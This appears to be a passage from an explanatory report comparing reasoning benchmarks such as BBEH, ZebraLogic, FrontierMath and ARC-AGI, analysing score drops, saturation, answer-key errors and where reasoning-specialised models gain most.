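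In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The question is how likely the three are to be in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten groups of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must therefore be in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

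Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for the requirement that the three people sit together but not for their order, and gave the old answer of 1/12. But when Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times, Claude got it right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Across the whole test, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Neither model was allowed to use a programming tool, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

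The simple versions are the clearest test of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 32% on original problems from the MATH training set and 5% on those from the test set. On simple versions of the training problems, it scored 7%. It had evidently memorised many of the training problems without being able to solve similar ones. The scores of o1-mini show no such pattern.

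The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because a model can fail because it uses the old method or because the new one is too difficult. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 mistakes and estimated that memory caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By these rough estimates, most of the errors had other causes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability on easy questions by using close variants of each one. It has 544 questions in groups of four variants. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right in 85.8% of the groups.

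Most of that drop comes from the stricter scoring. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right about 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the failures are unlike the kiwi mistake. The leading models of late 2026 still get some easy questions wrong, but much less often than one might expect from GSM-NoOp.

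### Generating puzzles of a chosen size

A program can generate new puzzles as large as its developer wants. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for logic puzzles like the zebra puzzles in BBEH. The model has to match names, drinks and other attributes to a row of houses, and each name or drink belongs to only one house.

The program starts with a random solution and writes many true clues about it, such as "Arnold is not in the first house". It then removes clues one at a time, and after each removal a logic solver checks that only one solution remains. The finished puzzle has a single correct answer, which avoids the errors that affected HLE.

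A puzzle with N houses and M attributes, such as name and drink, has (N!)^M possible arrangements before the model uses any clues, where N! is the number of ways to order N things. Three houses with four attributes have 6⁴, or 1,296, arrangements, while six houses with six attributes have about 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues made 40 puzzles for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes, 1,000 in total. A model got credit for a puzzle only if it filled in every cell of the grid correctly.

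| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Over 10 billion | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Scores fall partly because larger grids offer more chances to make a mistake. Puzzles in the smallest group have about eight cells on average, and those in the largest have 29. If GPT-4o had been equally accurate on every cell, its 80% score on the smallest puzzles would imply about 44% on the largest. It scored 0.5%, so each cell must have become much harder to fill in as the puzzles grew.

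The number of arrangements is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a large puzzle may have clues that lead straight to the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often a standard logic solver ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack. Most models struggled once that count passed 20.

The comparison slightly favours o1. Lin and colleagues ran it three times and used the best result, but ran the other models only once. This can't explain its 42-point lead over GPT-4o on the largest puzzles, but it makes the smaller lead over R1 less certain.

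Generated puzzles are also convenient for training models such as R1, because a developer can produce any number of them and a program can check every answer. A model trained on these puzzles could do very well on ZebraLogic without improving as much at other kinds of reasoning.

These results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. Artificial Analysis doesn't include ZebraLogic, GSM-Symbolic or MATH-Perturb among its current or legacy evaluations. If models solve all the ZebraLogic puzzles, a developer can generate larger ones. A puzzle with seven houses and seven attributes would have about 8 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements.

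### What a drop in score can show

The drops in GPT-4o's scores from one test to another measure different weaknesses. It lost 16 points from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, 5 from the original MATH problems to their simple versions, 28 from the originals to their hard versions, and almost 80 from the smallest ZebraLogic puzzles to the largest.

MMLU-Pro covers broadly the same topics as MMLU but changes both the questions and the number of answer options. GPT-4o scored lower on the harder MMLU-Pro, but we can't tell from the drop whether it lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. BBEH has a similar problem because it tests the same broad skills as BBH with different tasks.

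HLE has no older set of questions to compare against, and its first scores were low because its developers chose questions that models got wrong. Later scores are more informative, especially those on the cleaned versions. GPQA Diamond's early scores are easier to interpret because its developers didn't select questions this way.

The simple versions of problems in MATH-Perturb barely change the wording or the solution method. A large drop in accuracy on them is good evidence that a model relied on memory, provided the new numbers don't make the problems harder. The hard versions keep most of the wording but change the method, so a drop may be due to reliance on memory, greater difficulty or both.

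ZebraLogic keeps the rules the same and changes the size of the puzzle. It therefore gives the clearest evidence of how much a model's accuracy falls as a problem grows, but only for one kind of logic puzzle.

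## Do the harder versions stay hard?

Most of the harder reasoning tests of the past two years didn't stay hard for long. The best average accuracy on BBEH was 54.2% in February 2025, and by mid-2026 a fairly small open model had reached 74.4%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best models went from single-digit scores to over 80% in less than a year. Scores rose mainly because models improved, but also because developers train on similar tasks, test questions leak, and benchmark makers correct errors in their answer keys.

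### What saturated benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues, who found 29 of 60 text benchmarks saturated, also looked for features the saturated ones share. They took most of their benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers on new models, and left out any that appeared in fewer than five reports or lacked a usable leaderboard. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and languages, who wrote the questions, and whether the answers were public.

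Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index measures how tightly the top five models cluster, but not whether they are near the maximum score. LiveBench, whose developers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues regard this as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some that models haven't mastered.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the previous two years. That difference could be due to chance, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed the properties together. The 43% is more striking than the trend, because it means that many benchmarks saturate within two years.

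Test size was the other consistent predictor. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula for the index. If the best model scores 94% and the fifth best 91%, the index is 0.94 for a test of 100 questions and 0.52 for one of 10,000. A larger test makes it easier to tell two models apart, but the finding doesn't show that models' scores stay further apart on larger tests.

Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. If private benchmarks saturate as often as public ones, all four would still be unsaturated about 6% of the time by chance, so even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

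Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with free-form answers. English-only tests were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which explains much of the difference.

Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BBH as examples that remain unsaturated after long use, but both examples are questionable. Leading models had passed 90% on BBH by early 2025, and The Decoder described the first two versions of ARC-AGI as effectively saturated when the third came out in March 2026. BBH may appear unsaturated because developers stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, leaving the leaderboard with older models whose scores vary more. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models.

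A study like this can show which kinds of benchmark are saturated at one moment, but not how quickly each became saturated or whether hiring experts would make a new benchmark last longer. Experts may just write harder questions, in which case equally hard questions from anyone else would last as long. To separate the effect of expertise from that of difficulty, researchers would have to build similar tests in different ways and follow the scores for several years.

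### BBEH scores since 2025

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives BBEH scores for five sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models with a thinking mode, and for the older Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Parameters | Thinking mode | BBEH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | On | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion (3.8 billion active at a time) | On | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | On | 53.0% |
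| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | On | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | On | 21.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | None | 19.3% |

These scores are average accuracies, which the technical report calls "micro average", a term from the BBEH paper. Gemma 3 27B can be used to check this, because Kazemi and colleagues had measured its average accuracy at 18.8% and its harmonic mean at 4.9%.

Average accuracy on BBEH rose by 20 points, from 54.2% to Gemma 4's 74.4%. Comparing Gemma 4's score with BBEH's best-known figure, 44.8%, would suggest a rise of 30 points, because that figure is a harmonic mean. Researchers still use both measures. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), for example, reports the harmonic mean.

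The smaller models show how quickly the test became easier to pass. Gemma 4 12B almost matched the best score of February 2025, and a compressed version needs less than 8 GB of memory for its parameters, little enough for many laptops. Gemma 4 E2B scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B with less than a tenth of the parameters. However, according to the Google DeepMind model card, Gemma 3 ran without thinking, so this comparison combines the effects of a newer model and of reasoning at length.

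Gemma 4 31B is probably not the best model on BBEH. In June 2026 it ranked 43rd on Arena, a site where people compare pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Arena measures people's preferences rather than models' reasoning, but some of the 42 models ranked above Gemma would very likely beat its BBEH score of 74.4%. BBEH may therefore be close to saturation. Researchers would need average accuracies for several leading models to confirm this.

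Tests that require more knowledge have stayed harder for small models. Gemma 4 31B scored only 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. BBEH questions contain most of the information needed to answer them, so a small model that reasons well can do well on BBEH.

### FrontierMath's wrong answers

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps all but 12 of them private. A model can run Python code while it works and must submit a short program that returns its answer.

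The benchmark contained many more errors than Epoch AI had thought. At the time of an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, after people had checked the problems.

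According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the team corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Errors were nearly as common in Tier 4, the hardest, as in the other tiers. The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

Models scored higher on FrontierMath after an audit corrected errors in the benchmark, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Repairs to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar effect.

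The errors also misled Epoch AI about what models could do. At the time of its earlier analysis, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% and judged that another 20% were probably beyond those models. But 42% of the problems turned out to be faulty, so many probably went unsolved because a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

A wrong answer key is easy to miss on a very hard test. If every model is marked wrong, the question just looks difficult, and few people can check it. The error stands out when most models can answer the question correctly.

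FrontierMath is nearly saturated. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, or about 36 of the 41 private problems. The standard error is about five points, so even Tier 4 can no longer separate models that score close to this level.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

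Version 1 stayed hard for about five years. According to ARC Prize (2024), which runs the benchmark and an annual competition, the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning-specialised model o3-preview scored 75.7%, at about $200 per puzzle.

ARC Prize released version 2 in March 2025. People with no special training could solve every puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), but models could solve very few. Claude Opus 4 in thinking mode had the best score, 8.6%, in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025).

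Version 2 was at first too hard to show much difference between the two kinds of model. On version 1, the reasoning-specialised o3 scored 60.8% and the general-purpose Grok 3 scored 5.5%, a gap of 55 points. On version 2, they scored 6.5% and 0%. A test can therefore understate the difference between models when scores are near zero, as well as when they are near the maximum.

Scores on version 2 then rose quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% that November, at $0.20 per puzzle. IntuitionLabs lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

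The competition systems reached these scores offline and on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard for version 2 with an open model and four graphics cards. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training rather than a single technique.

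Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and plan several moves ahead. People can solve all the games, but leading models scored below 1% at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty came from the software that passes information between the game and the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when this software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may have to work out again what it had already learned about a game.

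ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and is the same for every company's models. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

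The setup also changed how much extra reasoning helped. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98% at every level from medium up. Higher effort levels were cheaper because the model needed fewer moves to finish a game.

Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. The standard setup compares companies' models under equal conditions, while the adapter scores better reflect what a model can do in a product that keeps its reasoning. Judged by the adapter scores, version 3 was nearly solved within six months of its release.

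Better models still account for most of the rise. In ARC Prize's own tests, the score rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. A change that tripled one model's score can't explain a rise of that size, unless the standard setup changed a great deal in those months.

ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in early 2027. It is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

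### Why scores rise

Corrected answers explain part of the rise in scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but probably very little of it on BBEH. Gemma 3 27B scored 18.8% in the original BBEH tests and 19.3% in Google DeepMind's later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If corrections or looser scoring had made the benchmark much easier, the model's score should have risen by more than half a point.

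Leaked questions are harder to rule out. Google DeepMind's pre-training data for Gemma 4 ends in January 2025, a month before BBEH came out, and the company says it removed benchmark questions from the data. But Kazemi and colleagues based at least ten of BBEH's 23 tasks on earlier datasets, some of which may have been in the pre-training data. Google DeepMind gives no cutoff date for the data used in later training.

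Gemma 4 also improved on questions written after January 2025. Gemma 4 31B solved 89.2% of the maths problems from the 2026 AIME, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B. Leaked questions in the pre-training data can't explain that gain.

OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could give its models an advantage. But a model from Anthropic, which has no such access, led the corrected Tier 4 in June, so the high scores there don't depend on having seen the problems. The 91.25% on ARC-AGI was achieved on puzzles that the competitors could not see.

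Keeping questions private doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar ones. One tester gave models ARC puzzles as numbers without explaining which colour each number stood for, and some models still named the right colours while solving them. They had evidently learned the format from ARC data. That gave them practice a newcomer would lack, though it doesn't mean they had seen the answers.

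Specialised training may help even a very small model score well. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for version 2. The best general model had scored 8.6% in June 2025, though on a different set of puzzles. A model that small can't have much general knowledge, so its score probably comes from training on similar puzzles.

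On BBEH, the direct evidence for such an effect is weaker. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a model with about seven billion parameters on automatically generated reasoning tasks and raised its average accuracy on BBEH by about three percentage points to 14.3%, a relative gain of 27%. Before the training, the model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer to each task. A larger model with more training might gain more, but the gain in this experiment is far too small to explain a score of 74.4%.

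Practice on similar tasks is not sharply distinct from a real improvement in reasoning, because developers create reasoning models by training them on problems with checkable answers. Gemma 4 31B beat Gemma 3 27B by 55 points on BBEH, 68 on the AIME and 42 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Practice for any one of these tests can't easily explain gains on all three, because the tests are so different. The gains suggest a broader improvement, at least on questions with a single checkable answer.

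## How large is the gap, and on which tasks does it appear?

The size of the gap on BBEH depends on how the task scores are averaged. By harmonic mean, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8% and the best reasoning-specialised model, o3-mini at high effort, scored 44.8%, a ratio of 4.6. By average accuracy, the same two models scored 23.9% and 54.2%, a ratio of 2.3. By either measure, most of the lead comes from tasks such as counting, scheduling and arithmetic, and there is little or no lead on sarcasm, humour and causation.

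Kazemi and colleagues told every model to think step by step, so the general-purpose models wrote out their reasoning too. The BBEH gap is therefore the difference that remains when both kinds of model write out their reasoning.

### Why the harmonic mean doubles the ratio

With the one percentage point that BBEH adds to each task score, the harmonic mean is:

score = 23 ÷ (sum over the 23 tasks of 1 ÷ (accuracy + 1))

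Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 59.5% on Movie Recommendation, which adds 1/60.5, or 0.017, to its sum. It scored 1.5% on Object Properties, which adds 1/2.5, or 0.4, and 0.5% on Temporal Sequences, which adds 1/1.5, or 0.667. Its total across all tasks is 2.352, which gives 23 ÷ 2.352, or 9.8. The total for o3-mini is 0.513, which gives 44.8.

Object Properties and Temporal Sequences together account for 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's sum. In the first, a model tracks a large collection of objects while their properties change. In the second, it looks for a meeting time that fits several people's calendars. Gemini 2.0 Flash got four of the 400 questions in these two tasks right. If it had got three Temporal Sequences questions right instead of one, its headline score would have been 11.0%.

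| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini (high) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, all 23 tasks | 9.8% | 44.8% | 4.6 |
| Harmonic mean without the two tasks | 16.3% | 43.6% | 2.7 |
| Average accuracy | 23.9% | 54.2% | 2.3 |
| Average accuracy, corrected for guessing | 17% | 50% | 3.0 |

The last row gives the estimated number of questions each model would have to solve to get its score if it guessed the rest at the benchmark's chance level of 8.4%.

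Average accuracy shows how many BBEH questions a model gets right, while the harmonic mean shows whether it is at least passable at every task. The harmonic mean is a poor guide to how many times better one model is than another. The paper's July 2025 conference version keeps the harmonic mean as its main metric but gives the average accuracies in its abstract.

Different weaknesses also lower the two models' harmonic means. Gemini 2.0 Flash loses most on tasks that require tracking details exactly over many steps. o3-mini's four lowest scores are on cartoon captions, unfamiliar languages, sarcasm and sports questions, and they account for 37% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate its harmonic mean.

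### The other reasoning models were much closer

The headline gap is between the best general-purpose model and the best reasoning-specialised model. The gap is much smaller for the other reasoning-specialised models that Kazemi and colleagues tested.

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 34.9% | 6.8% |
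| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 32.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | Reasoning | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General-purpose | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 22.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General-purpose | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General-purpose | 18.8% | 4.9% |

DeepSeek R1 answered more questions correctly than any general-purpose model, but its harmonic mean was lower than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. It scored zero on Object Properties and Temporal Sequences, and those two scores account for 59% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate its harmonic mean. Without them, its harmonic mean would be 15.4%, still just below the 16.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because R1 also did very badly on several other tasks. It scored below chance on four tasks, mostly because its responses exceeded their usable length before reaching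 an answer.

The distilled Qwen model, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, did no better on BBEH than Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Training a model to write long chains of thought therefore didn't guarantee a lead on the benchmark.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version are the most closely matched pair in the table because they come from the same line of models. Their average accuracies differ by nine points, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini differ by 30. However, the Thinking version was one of the two reference models, which may have lowered its score, so the nine-point gap is probably an underestimate.

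Of the two OpenAI models, o3-mini scored 2.4 times as high as GPT-4o by average accuracy, almost the same ratio as for the headline pair, but 7.5 times as high by harmonic mean. On BBEH Mini, the smaller version of the test, o3-mini led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 30 points and GPT-4o by 33. Kazemi and colleagues didn't report harmonic means for BBEH Mini because they thought the results might be too noisy with 20 questions per task.

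In early 2025, o3-mini led the best general-purpose model by about 30 points. That gap overstates the lead of reasoning-specialised models as a group, because the second-best of them led by 11 points.

### The gain was larger in competition mathematics

Kazemi and colleagues contrast BBEH with the AIME, the high-school mathematics competition that OpenAI had used to show what o1 could do. On the 2024 AIME, they report 13.4% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a gap of 74 points. On BBEH, the gap between the same two models was 32 points.

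Percentage points are an awkward unit for this comparison because the same gain can remove very different shares of a model's errors. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes about nine tenths.

Log-odds allow for this. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so a score of 75% gives odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above. Each increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

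| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH, average accuracy | 22.3% | 54.2% | 31.9 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.4% | 87.3% | 73.9 | 3.8 |

On BBEH, the odds of a correct answer were 0.29 for GPT-4o and 1.18 for o3-mini, about four times as high. On the AIME, they rose from 0.15 to 6.9, about 44 times as high. The gain was much larger in mathematics, whether measured in odds or percentage points, and the low starting point on both tests doesn't explain the difference. Using the 12% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o with one attempt per problem would raise the AIME gain only slightly, to about 50 times.

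BBEH mixes 23 tasks of very different difficulty, and the log-odds of an average score are not the same as the average of the tasks' log-odds. Calculating the gain in log-odds for each task and then averaging gives about 2.0, which is still only about half the gain on the AIME. GPT-4o scored zero on two tasks, and a zero score has no finite log-odds, so this calculation adds half a right answer and half a wrong one to those tasks.

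Some tasks showed much larger gains than the average. On Multistep Arithmetic, GPT-4o scored 5.5% and o3-mini 73.0%, a gain of 3.8 in log-odds, the same as on the AIME. On Object Counting, the gain was almost 5. The overall gain on BBEH was smaller because o3-mini scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o on some tasks and lower on two others.

### Gains by task

The table lists all 23 tasks in order of o3-mini's gain over GPT-4o, in percentage points. DeepSeek R1's scores are included for comparison.

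| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Gain | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Count one type of object in a very long list | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 | 76.5 |
| Temporal Sequences | Find a meeting time that fits several calendars | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 | 0.0 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Calculate with invented operations | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 | 46.5 |
| Buggy Tables | Reconstruct a damaged table and answer a query | 0.5 | 59.5 | +59.0 | 4.5 |
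| Object Properties | Track objects as their properties change | 0.0 | 56.5 | +56.5 | 0.0 |
| Word Sorting | Sort by an altered alphabet, or find a sorting error | 22.0 | 77.5 | +55.5 | 68.0 |
| Dyck Languages | Find the first mistake in a bracket-matching solution | 8.0 | 55.0 | +47.0 | 56.0 |
| Boolean Expressions | Work out the truth of long logical expressions | 22.5 | 67.0 | +44.5 | 55.5 |
| Zebra Puzzles | Match people to attributes using clues | 32.0 | 67.5 | +35.5 | 8.0 |
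| Shuffled Objects | Follow a long series of swaps | 14.0 | 49.5 | +35.5 | 6.0 |
| Spatial Reasoning | Follow moves around a map of objects | 14.0 | 48.5 | +34.5 | 37.0 |
| Time Arithmetic | Solve linked questions about dates and times | 45.5 | 76.5 | +31.0 | 77.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | Identify shapes from drawing commands | 22.5 | 52.5 | +30.0 | 1.5 |
| Web of Lies | Work out who is telling the truth | 14.5 | 43.0 | +28.5 | 29.5 |
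| Hyperbaton | Infer an unusual adjective order | 7.5 | 32.0 | +24.5 | 6.0 |
| Movie Recommendation | Choose films that a group would like | 61.0 | 84.0 | +23.0 | 59.5 |
| BoardgameQA | Apply game rules that may conflict | 41.0 | 53.0 | +12.0 | 75.5 |
| Disambiguation QA | Work out who or what a pronoun refers to | 51.7 | 58.3 | +6.6 | 50.0 |
| SportQA | Answer compound questions about sport | 25.0 | 26.5 | +1.5 | 29.0 |
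| Linguini | Infer the rules of an unfamiliar language | 15.5 | 17.0 | +1.5 | 19.5 |
| Causal Understanding | Judge what caused an outcome | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 54.5 |
| NYCC | Pick the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 |
| SARC Triples | Judge whether three replies are sarcastic | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 | 28.5 |

The six largest gains make up more than half of the total. On the bottom six tasks, the reasoning-specialised o3-mini averaged 33%, slightly below GPT-4o's 35%.

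Choosing the six tasks on which o3-mini gained least exaggerates the contrast, because some of those low gains will be due to bad luck. R1's results were not used to choose the tasks, so they provide a check. R1 gained at most four points over GPT-4o on each of the six, but 70 on Object Counting, 48 on Dyck Languages and 46 on Word Sorting.

Some of the differences could be due to chance, such as the seven-point loss on cartoon captions. On a task with 200 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly four or five points. The 14.5-point loss on sarcasm is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

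Kazemi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain most on formal problems, such as counting, planning, arithmetic, and data structures and algorithms. They find limited progress on what they call softer reasoning skills, such as common sense, humour, sarcasm and causal judgement. They argue that complex real-world problems usually require these softer skills.

The table broadly fits this reading, with a few exceptions. Linguini has definite answers that a solver can infer from examples, yet o3-mini barely improved on GPT-4o. BoardgameQA tests deduction, but o3-mini gained only 12 points, while R1 gained 34.5. In the other direction, o3-mini gained 23 points on Movie Recommendation, which depends on knowledge of films and people's tastes, while R1 dropped slightly.

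Later work on other tests suggests that the subject of a task matters less than whether it rewards working through steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with general-purpose ones on six benchmarks. The thinking models did better on four but worse on LogiQA2, where the general-purpose models scored 58.4%. LogiQA2 tests logical argument, and the paper attributes the result to questions that reward quick recognition of an argument's structure.

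The lack of gains on softer skills also appears outside BBEH. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. On two of the paper's benchmarks, ToMBench and ToMATO, raising a model's reasoning effort did not significantly change its score.

Kazemi and colleagues found that o3-mini's gain over GPT-4o also tended to grow with a task's average input length and with the length of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses, which they used as a rough measure of how much thinking a task needs. When they compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite, the larger model's gain also grew with input length but stayed mostly flat as the required thinking increased. Greater size and reasoning training therefore seem to help on somewhat different tasks. But these are only trends across about two dozen tasks, and several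 of the longest tasks are also among the most formal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of task type.

On the softer tasks, the larger Flash model scored little or no better than Flash-Lite in humour, common sense and causation, but 10.5 points higher in sarcasm. If neither a larger model nor one trained to reason does better on a task, the answer key may be part of the problem.

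### How the softer tasks got their answers

BBEH takes its answers on sarcasm, humour and causation from what people wrote or how they voted, so a program can't prove them correct as it can a count of objects. If those answers are noisy, even a perfect reasoner would lose marks, and a real difference between two models would look smaller than it is.

**Sarcasm.** The questions come from a collection of Reddit comments introduced in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017). Some Reddit users end sarcastic comments with "/s" so that nobody takes them literally. The collection labels comments with this tag as sarcastic and all others as not sarcastic.

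People often leave the tag off because they don't know about it or think the joke is obvious. Khodak and colleagues kept only comments by users who had already used the tag, then checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand. About 1% of the tagged comments were not sarcastic, and about 2% of the untagged comments were sarcastic. Since only 0.25% of all the comments had a tag, *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) estimates that only about 11% of sarcastic comments are tagged.

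Despite that figure, the great majority of untagged comments are correctly labelled, because sarcasm is rare. Each BBEH question asks about three replies, and a model must judge all three correctly. At the error rates above, between 3% and 6% of the questions would contain a wrong label. The true share could be higher if BBEH's untagged replies come from conversations with a lot of sarcasm. Khodak and colleagues note that a comment with one sarcastic reply often has others.

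Human scores give another estimate of the ceiling. Khodak and colleagues asked five people which of two replies to the same comment was sarcastic. They averaged 81.6% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. Each of the BBEH questions has three replies, so someone who judged each reply with those accuracies would get all three right in 54% or 78% of the questions. Those figures are probably somewhat high, since choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone, and the five people could read the whole conversation. Even so, GPT-4o (38.5%) and o3-mini (24.0%) have plenty of room to improve.

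Random label errors also can't explain why o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, because they pull every model towards the chance level and so would shrink GPT-4o's lead. The format does magnify the difference. If the three judgements are independent and equally hard, GPT-4o got about 73% of single replies right and o3-mini about 62%, a gap of 11 points instead of 14.5. But R1 also scored ten points below GPT-4o, so o3-mini's result doesn't look like a fluke.

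**Cartoon captions.** *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) collected over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon and the public rates them. The paper reports that the strongest captions get between 1,000 and 5,000 ratings each, while those unlikely to win get fewer than 100, because the rating system concentrates on the leaders.

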